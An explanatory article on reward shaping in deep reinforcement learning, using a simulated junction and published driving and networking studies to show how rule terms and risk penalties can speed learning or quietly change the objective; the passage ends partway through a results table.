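# Reward shaping with expert rules and probabilistic risk models in deep reinforcement learning

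## Basic ideas of reward, shaping and risk

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated road or a robot's workspace, and receives a number called the reward after each action. It gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. A designer writes the function that produces the reward, and reward shaping means adding terms to that function to help the agent learn. Some terms come from hand-written advice, such as keeping two seconds behind the car in front. Others come from a model that estimates the chance of an accident. Both kinds can speed up training, but they can also train the agent for a somewhat different task from the one the designer intended.

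### States, actions and value

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car at a junction, it might include the position and speed of the car and of the traffic around it. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Many tasks divide into episodes, which end when the agent reaches a final outcome, such as the car arriving or crashing, or when time runs out.

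The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If episodes have a known maximum length, the sum is finite without discounting, and the designer can set γ to 1. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the undiscounted sum as the correct objective for an episodic task, but note that nearly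 all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway because it helps deep learning algorithms train.

The rewards of an action often come later, so the agent needs a value function to estimate them. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls. For example, braking for a red light earns no reward in itself and takes time, but its value is high because it avoids later penalties.

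For the best possible policy, action values obey a rule that links each step to the next, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state) ]

Many learning algorithms use this equation to estimate Q. After each action, the agent observes the reward and the next state, then moves its estimate of Q slightly towards the right-hand side. The estimates settle after enough visits to every state, and the best policy is then to pick the action with the highest Q.

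An agent can store Q in a table when there are only a few hundred states, but not when states include camera images or continuous speeds, because it then hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network with many layers. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a version in which the network replaces the table and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Other methods train a network to choose actions directly, and many train one network to choose actions and a second to estimate value. In all these methods, adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for similar states, so a badly chosen reward in one part of the task can affect behaviour elsewhere.

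### A car at a junction

A small example makes these definitions concrete. A car stands at a junction and at each step may wait or cross. Waiting brings a reward of −0.1. Crossing ends the episode, with +10 if the car gets over safely and −100 if it crashes. Each step brings either a wide gap in the traffic, where crossing carries a crash probability of 0.02, or a narrow gap, where the probability is 0.20. The two are equally likely, and the car can tell which one it faces. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and there is no discounting. (No real road is this dangerous. The probabilities are large to keep the arithmetic short.)

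The expected return from crossing is then:

- in a wide gap, 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8
- in a narrow gap, 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−100) = −12

To decide whether to cross, the car also needs the value of waiting, which depends on what it will do later. This value can be calculated by working backwards from the last step, step 50. There, waiting is worth −0.1. In a narrow gap this is better than crossing, which is worth −12, but in a wide gap crossing is better, at 7.8. Averaged over the two gaps, arriving at the last step is worth (7.8 − 0.1) / 2 = 3.85. Waiting one step earlier is therefore worth −0.1 + 3.85 = 3.75, which is again better than crossing a narrow gap and worse than crossing a wide one. As the calculation moves back through earlier steps, the value of arriving at a step rises to 5.78, then 6.74, and approaches 7.7 without exceeding it, so waiting is never worth more than 7.6.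 The best policy at every step is therefore to cross in a wide gap and wait in a narrow one.

The limit is 7.7 because, on average, the car waits through one narrow gap before a wide one comes, so it loses 0.1 and then gains 7.8. The chance of 50 narrow gaps in a row is negligible.

| Policy | Expected return | Crashes per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross only in a wide gap | 7.7 | 20 |
| Cross at the first step, whatever the gap | −2.1 | 110 |
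| Never cross | −5.0 | 0 |

In the lower two rows, a car that pulls out blindly has a higher expected return than one that never moves, although it crashes in 11% of episodes. Ranking the rows by crash rate alone would give a different order. The car that never moves ranks lower on expected return because standing still for a whole episode carries a penalty of 5, while an 11% chance of losing 100 and an 89% chance of gaining 10 average out to a loss of only 2.1.

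Researchers have trained agents on rewards very similar to this one. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list a 2018 reward function by Isele and colleagues for crossings with a blocked view, which gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The junction rewards are exactly ten times larger. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are best, so both reward functions trade off delay against danger in the same way.

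### Why designers add terms

The backward calculation needs the crash probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. The agent has to estimate them by crossing many times and counting the outcomes. This is feasible at the junction because a single action determines the outcome and the result arrives at once. It is harder in most tasks of interest, where the outcome can depend on many actions and the result can arrive later.

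The usual difficulty is sparse reward, meaning a reward that is zero for almost every state and action. Goal-reaching tasks commonly have sparse or nearly sparse rewards. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard set-up as a reward at the goal and either zero or a small penalty everywhere else. Before its first success, the agent has no information about which actions lead towards the goal, so it acts more or less at random. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, random behaviour succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a million. According to *DISCOVER* (2025), standard methods must find the reward by chance before they can make progress, and this is extremely unlikely in long tasks.

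An agent that finds the reward may still fail to learn from it. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested several algorithms on DeepSea, a grid task where the agent must make a sequence of correct moves to reach the reward, and greater depth requires a longer sequence. Two well-known deep methods, A2C and DQN, solved most of their 15 runs at depth 12 but not at greater depths. PPO, another standard method, got no further than depth 8. In a separate test, Luo gave each run 12,000 episodes and recorded when the agent first reached the reward. At depth 14, A2C reached it in 12 of 15 runs, yet its success rate at the end of training was zero. These results come from toy grids and from particular algorithms with particular settings, but *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes systematic exploration under sparse rewards as poorly understood.

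Driving has a milder form of the same problem. Knox and colleagues point out that much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end. After half an hour, it is hard to say which of several thousand steering and braking decisions deserve the credit. A designer who knows that cars should keep to their lane will be tempted to reward that directly. The part of the reward computed from such a hand-written rule is called a rule term, and it adds reward when the agent follows the rule or subtracts it when the agent breaks the rule. The agent then gets feedback at every step from the start of training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, which helps a vehicle learn quickly to stay on the road.

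Accidents are sparse too. If an agent at the junction has tried the narrow gap five times, the chance that it has seen no crash is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About one agent in three will therefore have an average reward of +10 for narrow gaps, when the true figure is −12, and will keep crossing until a crash corrects the estimate. With realistic accident rates, the agent would need an enormous number of drives to learn this, and each correction would require a collision. A risk estimate can help the agent learn without waiting for crashes. It is a number, ideally a probability, for how likely a harmful event is from a given state and action, and it might come from a physical model of the traffic or from records of past accidents. A risk penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to that number every time, whether or not a crash follows, so the agent gets frequent small penalties instead of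 a rare large one.

Designers also give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, hoping they will find the task's reward sooner. Sotirchos and colleagues class many of these novelty bonuses as reward shaping and warn that they can bias what the agent finally learns. One known failure is an agent that fixates on a source of random noise because it always looks new, even though it is useless for the task.

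### Guiding learning or changing the objective

When a designer adds terms to a reward, it helps to distinguish the task metric, the true reward and the shaping reward. The task metric is how the designer measures success, for example by collisions per thousand crossings and average delay. The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, without any terms added to help learning. The shaping reward consists of those added terms. During training, the agent receives the sum of the two rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses separate symbols for the true and designed rewards and evaluates the final policy by its return under the true reward, however the policy was trained.

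Knox and colleagues recommend making the true return the same as the task metric where possible, but this is hard in driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that driving has several conflicting objectives whose importance varies with region, weather and type of road. The designer is not given a finished true reward, so the line between the true reward and shaping can be a matter of judgement. A penalty for collisions plainly belongs to the task, but a bonus for lane-keeping could be a hint about how to drive well, or it could reflect a traffic law that the designer wants the car to obey for its own sake.

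A term added to the reward can guide learning, so that the agent reaches the same best policy sooner, or it can change the objective, so that a different policy becomes the best one. A grid world in Knox's slides shows that the same rule, added with the same intention, can do either, depending on the size of the bonus. The agent must reach a goal cell and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it does, so its return is minus the travel time. Suppose we add a bonus b for each step that brings the agent closer to the goal. A step back followed by a step forward then changes the return by b − 2. If b is less than 2, this detour lowers the return, and the shortest route is still the best policy. If b is more than 2, every round trip raises the return, and the best policy is to move back and forth forever.

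Rewards for lane-keeping can cause less visible problems. According to the survey of motion planning, a bonus for staying near the centre line, combined with the usual safety terms, may leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic driver or a pedestrian more room. Both terms encode driving advice that is usually sound. Exceptions like these support the view of Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it.

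The literature does not use the word "shaping" consistently. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, at one point define it as a modification that improves learning without altering the best policy. Murphy defines it as adding any function to the reward, and says that in general this can alter the best policy. The broader definition is safer because it does not assume that the best policy stays the same, which needs to be checked. Shaping that leaves the set of best policies unchanged is called policy invariant. Some forms of shaping have this property by construction, notably potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a number assigned to each state. An arbitrary bonus or penalty is not guaranteed to have it.

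A designer sometimes has good reason to change the objective, for example after deciding that the −100 in the table above is too small a penalty for a crash. The designer should record this as a correction to the true reward, since it changes the standard by which every policy is judged. Problems arise when a term meant as a hint changes that standard unnoticed. Knox and colleagues describe how such a term can speed up learning, which pleases the designer, while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A learning curve drawn from the shaped reward will not reveal this loss, because the bonuses count as success. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend writing the true reward first, on its own, and plotting both returns during training.

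## Turning hand-written rules into reward

Driving advice usually starts as a sentence, such as "keep two seconds behind the car in front". To turn it into a rule term, the designer chooses variables the car can measure, writes a test on them, decides how to score a violation, weights the score and combines it with the rest of the reward. Each step can lose part of the sentence's meaning, and this loss often determines whether the term only guides learning or changes the task.

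### From a sentence to a number

For the two-second rule, the variables are the distance d to the car in front and the car's own speed v. Their ratio h = d/v is the time headway, the number of seconds the car would need to cover the gap. The car follows the rule if h ≥ 2. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, h is 1.5, so the car breaks the rule. The designer still has to decide what the rule's wording leaves open, such as which car is "in front" on a bend or during a lane change, and how to treat a stationary queue, where v is zero and h is undefined.

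The simplest score is a fixed penalty of size w:

F = −w if h < 2, and 0 otherwise

A fixed penalty w per time step ignores how severe the violation is. A headway of 1.9 seconds gets the same penalty as one of 0.2 seconds, so a car that is far too close does not reduce its penalty by dropping back a little, and the penalty doesn't indicate to the agent which way to move. The total penalty also depends on the length of a time step. If the car follows too closely for one second, it loses w in a simulator with one step per second and 10w in one with ten.

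A graded penalty grows with the shortfall:

F = −w × max(0, 2 − h)

Now the car at 1.5 seconds loses 0.5w and improves its reward with every metre it drops back. But the limit is no longer firm. A headway of 1.9 seconds reduces the reward by only 0.1w, and if faster progress at the shorter gap adds more than that, the best policy is to follow at 1.9 seconds.

Both formulas give 0 both when the car obeys the rule and when there is no car in front. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) separates these cases by scoring each traffic rule −1 if the car violates it, 0 if it does not apply and +1 if the car satisfies it. The reward averages the scores of the rules that apply, adds a small bonus for the fraction satisfied, and subtracts a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. The average weights every rule equally, so with four active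 rules and one violation it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, whichever rule the car breaks. The training method compares candidate actions in the same situation, so a positive score does not by itself encourage a violation. But if one candidate breaks only a serious rule and another breaks only a trivial one, their rule scores are equal, and only the expert penalty can separate them.

Most published driving rewards add terms like these together. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, catalogue the terms used in around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The most common are penalties for collisions, terms for holding a target speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre. They cite about 70 papers for collision penalties but only seven for penalties on traffic offences such as running a red light.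 The table lists some of their definitions alongside cases they miss.

| Advice | Reward term in the catalogue | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in your lane | Penalty for distance from the lane centre | Moving over to give a cyclist room |
| Drive smoothly | Penalty for rapid changes in acceleration or steering | Emergency stops and swerves |
| Obey signs and signals | Penalty for each offence | How dangerous the offence was |
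| Reach the destination | Bonus on arrival | How the car drove on the way |
| Keep clear of obstacles | Reward for a safe distance in tight spaces | Whether the car makes any progress |

Reward terms with the same name can work in opposite directions. Delavari and colleagues define the brake term as either a penalty for hard or unnecessary braking or a reward for timely braking. They define the speed penalty as applying to speeding or, in some papers, to not moving. Their catalogue also includes a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would earn.

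### A bonus for stopping at the line

The junction example shows how much damage such a bonus can do. Suppose a designer adds the rule "stop at the line" and gives the car a reward of 0.2 for every step it waits there. The net reward for waiting rises from −0.1 to 0.1 per step. Crossing is still worth 7.8 in a wide gap and −12 in a narrow one, and an episode still lasts at most 50 steps.

The same backward calculation puts the value of arriving at the last step at (7.8 + 0.1)/2 = 3.95, so waiting one step earlier is worth 0.1 + 3.95 = 4.05. Continuing back gives:

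| Steps remaining | Value of waiting | Best action in a wide gap (crossing = 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Cross |
| 2 | 4.05 | Cross |
| 3 | 6.03 | Cross |
| 4 | 7.01 | Cross |
| 5 | 7.51 | Cross |
| 6 | 7.75 | Cross |
| 7 | 7.88 | Wait |
| 8 | 7.98 | Wait |
| 50 | 12.18 | Wait |

With seven or more steps remaining, the car earns a higher shaped return by waiting, even when the gap is wide. It stands at the line for 44 steps, collecting the bonus, and looks for a wide gap only when six steps remain. On average it waits 45 steps, compared with one for a car that crosses at the first wide gap. The longer wait raises the shaped return from 7.9 to 12.2 but lowers the true return from 7.7 to 3.2. It doesn't make the car safer, because the car still crosses in a wide gap in 98% of episodes and still crashes about 20 times per 1,000.

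As in the grid world, the bonus has a threshold, here 0.1, which is the penalty for each step of waiting. Below it, the original policy remains the best. With a bonus of 0.11, just above the threshold, the car does not take wide gaps until nine steps remain.

One fix is to distinguish good stops from bad ones. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a moderate reward for correct stops, such as those at red lights, and an equal penalty for unnecessary ones, to keep the car from being overcautious. At the junction, the agent would get +0.2 for waiting in a narrow gap and −0.2 for waiting in a wide one. Waiting in a wide gap would then be worth at most 7.6, less than the 7.8 from crossing, so the original policy would be best again. However, the designer must write a test for when a stop is unnecessary, and at the junction this is the decision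 the agent was supposed to learn. The same paper found that its distance-based stopping rewards did not produce consistent compliance, and it added an imaginary lead vehicle to make the car stop more reliably.

### Multiplying instead of adding

When penalties add up, standing still can become the best option without any bonus for stopping. Suppose a car earns 0.5 for progress and loses 0.3 for being off-centre and 0.3 for a jerky turn. Its reward is −0.1, so it would do better to stay put and earn 0. A designer can avoid this by turning each rule into a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplying:

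r = progress × f₁ × f₂ × …

With two factors of 0.7, the same car earns 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245. Bad driving still lowers the reward, but moving forward always earns more than standing still.

In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) use a reward of this kind to train a driving policy from recorded journeys. The reward for each 0.1-second step is progress along the route multiplied by six factors: staying on the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Progress counts as zero if the car moves backwards, and distance beyond what the speed limit allows earns nothing extra. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5 and the others never fall below 0.1, so poor driving cannot reverse the incentive to move.

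Multiplication also loses information. A factor has no effect when the reward is already zero, so the direction factor doesn't penalize a stationary car for facing the wrong way. A violation also lowers the reward by less when other violations have already reduced it. Halving a factor removes 0.25 from a reward of 0.5, but only 0.005 from a reward of 0.01. No factor can make the reward negative, so a collision could never take away more than the reward for progress in that step.

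Selim and colleagues therefore combine several forms. They subtract extra penalties when the car comes close to leaving the road or when the time to collision falls below 0.95 seconds. If the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area at any point in a 3.2-second stretch, the stretch scores −5 and the learning algorithm adds no expected future reward. Their driving policy scored well on standard benchmarks, but their experiments compare training methods under this one reward, so they do not show whether multiplying works better than adding.

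### Priorities among rules

Sums and products both allow a large enough gain on one rule to make up for a violation of another. People often mean something stricter. "Never hit anyone, and within that limit obey the signs, and within that limit hurry" is a priority order. If C₁ is the violation of the most important rule, C₂ that of the next and so on, policy A is better than policy B when

C₁(A) < C₁(B), or C₁(A) = C₁(B) and C₂(A) < C₂(B), and so on down the list.

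This is called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order. It keeps the ranking in the original sentence, but even a tiny difference in a higher-ranked goal outweighs any difference in a lower-ranked one. If crash probability ranks first at the junction and delay second, never crossing beats every other policy because its crash probability is zero, and the car stands still for the whole episode. Delay would matter only between policies with equal crash probabilities, and exact ties are rare when a neural network estimates the probabilities.

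*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in driving, where under a strict order a negligible gain in clearance can outweigh substantial progress and leave the car stationary. The paper uses one network with a separate output for each objective, and each output estimates the distribution of future returns for every action. The algorithm starts with the most important objective and discards the actions that are clearly worse on it. Actions that differ by less than a set tolerance count as equal, and lower objectives decide between them. The order can also be partial, with two objectives left unranked against each other. In CARLA, the agent had higher success rates and fewer collisions and off-road events than agents trained with two standard versions of the same algorithm.

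A tolerance restores sensible behaviour at the junction. With a tolerance of 0.03 on crash probability, crossing a wide gap with a crash probability of 0.02 is treated as equal in safety to waiting, so the car crosses to reduce delay. Crossing a narrow gap, at 0.20, exceeds the tolerance, so the car waits. But the tolerance also sets how much danger is accepted for faster progress, so the designer has to choose it as carefully as a penalty weight.

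A simpler approach keeps a single reward and gives higher-priority rules much larger weights, as in some earlier driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss. This only approximates a priority order. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, breaking the second rule eleven times incurs a larger penalty than breaking the first rule once.

Priorities also handle some exceptions and conflicts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) ranks three German motorway rules in this order: keeping a safe distance, obeying a no-overtaking sign, and not driving faster than traffic to the left. If the car cannot satisfy all three, it should give up the lower-ranked rules first. However, one fixed ranking may not suit every vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, arranges rules in groups that the user can reorder. For an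 ambulance on duty, progress can rank above the rules of the road, so the ambulance may drive against the traffic. The benchmark also includes an algorithm that starts from a default order and swaps groups until the ranking agrees better with human judgements of recorded trajectories.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. If another driver cuts in, the car suddenly has too little distance through no fault of its own, and a fair rule gives it time to recover. A test on the current distance and speed cannot express this. Temporal logic can, because it adds operators such as "always" and "once in the last few seconds" to ordinary logic. The safe-distance rule used by Huang and colleagues amounts to:

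always: if another car is ahead in the same lane, and it did not cut in within the last t_c seconds, keep a safe distance from it.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, gives a number, called the robustness, for how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For the rule "always keep a headway of at least 2 seconds", the robustness is the smallest value of h − 2 over the trajectory, where h is the headway in seconds. Headways of 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 and 3.0 seconds give a robustness of −0.2. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their two values, and for "or" it is the larger.

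A reward based on robustness depends only on the worst moment of a journey and ignores how long that moment lasts. If the lowest headway is 1.8 seconds, robustness is the same whether that headway lasts one second or ten minutes. Robustness can also mix units. When a rule combines a distance in metres with a headway in seconds, robustness takes the smaller value, and which one is smaller depends on how the designer scales them.

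Huang and colleagues use robustness as the reward for a value function, which helps a conventional motion planner choose between possible trajectories. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead cannot prevent a violation if the car needs longer than that to avoid it. In their example, a car is overtaking a long truck while approaching a no-overtaking sign. The car obeys the rule until it reaches the sign, but by the time the planner takes the sign into account, the truck blocks the way back to the right lane. A value function can learn that such states lead to a violation and favour moving right earlier. Huang and colleagues report that on recorded German motorway traffic, their model predicted and prevented violations beyond the planner's horizon.

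The original version of Huang and colleagues' third rule forbids driving faster than traffic to the left, with several exceptions. They left out some of these exceptions because their dataset has few of the broad lane markings and ramps involved. A rule term can include an exception only if the designer has a variable that detects it.

A reward machine handles sequences more directly, using a small set of states and transitions to track which events have happened. The reward depends on both the machine's current state and the agent's action. The rule "stop at the line" needs only two states, "has not stopped yet" and "has stopped". At the first time step when the agent is standing at the line, the machine moves to the second state and the agent earns a bonus. It earns no bonus for later steps.

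With a single bonus of 0.3, waiting at the first step is worth 0.3 − 0.1 + 7.7 = 7.9, which is more than the 7.8 from crossing a wide gap at once. The car therefore stops for one step and then crosses at the next wide gap. It waits two steps on average instead of 45, and its true return is 7.6. A single bonus of 0.2 would be just too small to make the car stop when the first gap is wide. The agent also needs the machine's state as an input, because otherwise the same view of the junction would sometimes earn a bonus and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could detect. The machine loses information about how much the car slowed, since it counts both a car that slows to walking pace and one that drives through at full speed as not having stopped.

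Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar mechanism outside driving. Their test system was Aurora, a deep reinforcement learning program that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. They wanted to stop it from taking bandwidth from other senders, so they wrote a short program, a scenario, that counts consecutive increases in the sending rate and forbids a third. When the agent takes a forbidden action, its reward R becomes

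αR − Δ

where α and Δ are constants. They set α to 0, which discards the original reward for that step. They report Δ as −4.5 although they define it as non-negative, and the evident meaning is that each forbidden increase earns −4.5. Penalties smaller than 2 had too little effect, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning of the main task.

Adding the scenario reduced the share of steps in which the agent made a third consecutive increase from about 9–11% to 0.34%, with similar overall reward. Training took about 40,000 epochs, compared with 3,000 without the scenario. The result comes from a self-described work-in-progress report and covers one rule on one system.

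### Learning a rule from examples of bad behaviour

An engineer may recognise bad behaviour without being able to write a rule against it. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) start from examples instead. They record the states and actions of a trained agent and have an expert label each state–action pair as desirable or undesirable. An algorithm then fits a decision tree, which labels a pair through a series of yes-or-no tests on its state and action. The engineer can read the tree, correct it where the expert's labels were wrong or incomplete, and use it when retraining the agent.

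During this second training, when a label is undesirable, the algorithm multiplies a positive reward by a modifier m between 0 and 1, or divides a negative reward by m. With m = 0.1, a reward of +1 falls to 0.1 and a reward of −1 falls to −10. The same mistake therefore lowers the reward by 0.9 in the first case and by 9 in the second, and it has no effect when the reward is zero. Carmel and Katz call their formula arbitrary and note that an additive term would also work.

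They tested the method on Aurora, on a traffic-light controller for one intersection, and on the computer game Snake.

| Task | Undesirable behaviour | Reduction in its frequency | Effect on average reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Sending more slowly on a nearly perfect network | About 60% | None, or a gain | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89.4% | Gain | About 11% per episode |
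| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | Loss of about 1.5% | About 1% |

Lower modifiers generally reduced the bad behaviour further. The reward often rose as well, because the labelled behaviour was usually bad for the task. Sending slowly on a clear network wastes capacity, and a green light for an empty lane delays traffic. In these two tasks, the new term mostly encouraged the same behaviour as the original reward. In Snake, the harshest penalties slightly reduced performance, so the new term conflicted slightly with the original reward.

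The tree is useful to an engineer only if its tests make sense, so the engineer supplies a grammar, which lists the quantities the tree may test. The traffic-light grammar includes the average number of occupied segments near the intersection. With that grammar, the tree was 10 levels deep and over 99% accurate. When Carmel and Katz used the Snake grammar instead, the tree grew to 20 levels, and they found it harder to interpret. Choosing the grammar is the same task as choosing the variables for a hand-written rule.

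These experiments do not fully test the method's main promise, which is to spare the engineer from writing the rule. Carmel and Katz used explicit criteria to find their labelled examples. For Aurora, they looked for very low latency and for ratios of packets sent to packets received below 1.2 in all ten recent readings. The fitted tree used thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so it largely recovered a rule they already had. An expert who labels thousands of cases by intuition would be less consistent. Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial of the labelling and want to extend it to whole sequences of actions. The tree currently classifies one state–action pair at a time, so it could not express the ban on three consecutive increases unless the state included the agent's recent actions.

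The two Aurora rules also show how sensible advice can conflict. On a clear network, the scenario penalises a third consecutive increase, and the tree penalises a decrease. After two increases, an agent trained with both could avoid a penalty only by holding its rate steady. Adding a rule against leaving capacity unused would penalise that too, and the agent would then break whichever rule carried the smallest penalty.

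### Rules that specify a means

The ban on three consecutive increases was meant to leave other senders a fair share of the network. An agent can obey it and still increase in two steps out of three, by repeatedly increasing twice and then holding once. It can also make each increase larger. Yerushalmi and colleagues measured how often the agent broke the rule, which fell to 0.34%, but they did not measure how much bandwidth other senders received, so it remains unknown whether those senders got a fair share.

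The no-overtaking rule has the same weakness. The sign forbids overtaking, but the formula used by Huang and colleagues tests whether the car is in the rightmost lane. A car in the left lane of an otherwise empty motorway breaks the formula without overtaking anyone. A designer can look for such gaps by trying to think of a case where the agent follows the rule but defeats its purpose, like the car that stands at the line for 44 steps, and another where it breaks the rule but serves its purpose.

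Specifying a means is reasonable when people want the means for its own sake, or when the outcome is too rare to learn from. If there is a stop sign, the law requires the car to stop even when the gap is wide, so the true reward should include the stop, and the policy that returned 7.7 is unacceptable. If there is no sign and the designer added the rule only as a hint about safe driving, the single stop lowers the return by 0.1 per episode and prevents no crashes, since the car crosses in a wide gap either way.

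## Turning risk estimates into reward

A rule term for stopping at the line treats wide and narrow gaps alike. A risk penalty varies with the danger. If p̂(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s, the penalty is

F = −λ × p̂(s, a)

where λ sets how much a given risk costs. When p̂ is the true probability of a crash at that step, simple arithmetic gives the penalty's effect on the objective. But many published risk terms use numbers between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities, and their effect is harder to predict.

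### Where risk estimates come from

The risk estimates that take the least computation come from geometry. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 6 seconds. This ranks situations by urgency but doesn't give the probability of a crash, which requires data on how often cars in this position go on to crash. Time to collision also misses some dangers. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed have no finite time to collision, but if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will probably hit it.

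A model that predicts how other road users will move can estimate the probability of a crash. Suppose it predicts a 30% chance that an approaching van won't slow down, and pulling out would cause a crash only in that case. The risk of pulling out is then 0.3. More detailed models predict a probability distribution over each vehicle's possible positions and calculate how much of it overlaps the car's own path. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so a model that leaves out distracted drivers will underestimate the risk.

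Another method is to simulate the situation many times, with random variation in what the other drivers do. If 20 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a crash, the estimated crash probability is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.004. Estimating the probability of rare crashes takes far more runs, since a one-in-a-million crash will almost never appear in a thousand. A single run with no random variation predicts one outcome and gives no probability.

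A classifier learns from recorded outcomes which states and actions tend to precede harm. Its output can be treated as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that its estimates match observed frequencies. One can check this by counting the crashes among actions rated close to 0.02. A calibrated classifier should show about 20 crashes per 1,000 such actions, give or take four or five.

Some recent designs use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to measure how closely an image of the traffic matches a sentence describing danger.

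| Source | What it computes | Probability or score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision or distance | Urgency or closeness | Score |
| Motion prediction | Chance that paths overlap | Probability, if the predicted spread is realistic |
| One simulated run | A single predicted outcome | Score |
| Many random simulated runs | Share of runs that crash | Probability, if the simulator is realistic |
| Classifier | Chance of harm, learned from outcomes | Probability, if calibrated |
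| Image–text similarity | Likeness of a picture to a sentence | Score |

### Driving rewards built on scores

A score can still improve driving because it ranks some situations as worse than others. But the weight λ has no fixed meaning in that case, so the designer has to find by experiment how much caution a given value produces.

The simplest score is a fixed penalty for a risky event. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a simulated racetrack with obstacles. They raised the penalty for risky driving from 1 to 200 per step and left the collision penalty at 600. The paper is inconsistent about whether the risk penalty applies to leaving the track or to driving close to its edge. Either way, three risky steps, or 0.06 seconds at 50 steps per second, incur the same total penalty as hitting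 an obstacle.

With PPO, one of three learning algorithms Wu and colleagues tried, the car left the track 5 times in 1,000 test episodes, down from 721. It also spent less time near the edge, and average survival rose from 1.7 to 3.7 seconds per episode. The other two algorithms hardly changed, with departures going from 771 to 769 for one and staying at zero for the other. Wu and colleagues also increased the bonus for exploring new parts of the track and lengthened the training episodes, so the experiment does not show how much of PPO's improvement came from the risk penalty.

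Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, built a smoother score for emergency braking. Three vehicles drive in a line, the front one brakes as hard as it can, and the agent controls the middle one. For each neighbouring vehicle, the risk penalty adds two parts:

risk score = σ(−TTC/τ) + σ(k × (d_target − d))

Here TTC is the time to collision, d is the gap, d_target is the desired gap, and τ and k are scaling constants. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With τ set to 2 seconds for illustration, a time to collision of 6 seconds scores 0.05 on the first part and one of 1 second scores 0.38. The score of 0.38 does not mean a 38% chance of a crash, since a different τ would give the same situation a different score.

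The formula also needs an exception for vehicles that are moving apart, because their closing speed is negative and so is their time to collision. At −6 seconds, the first part of the formula is 0.95, which is higher than its value for two vehicles about to touch. Wang and colleagues state no rule for this case, so anyone who implements the formula should set the first part to zero when the gap is growing.

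Their final system does not rely on the learned policy alone. Before braking, it simulates the policy forward and adds up the predicted harm, which grows with the square of the impact speed. It compares this with the harm from the best constant braking rate and uses whichever strategy does less. The researchers tested it on 10,000 random emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 metres:

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
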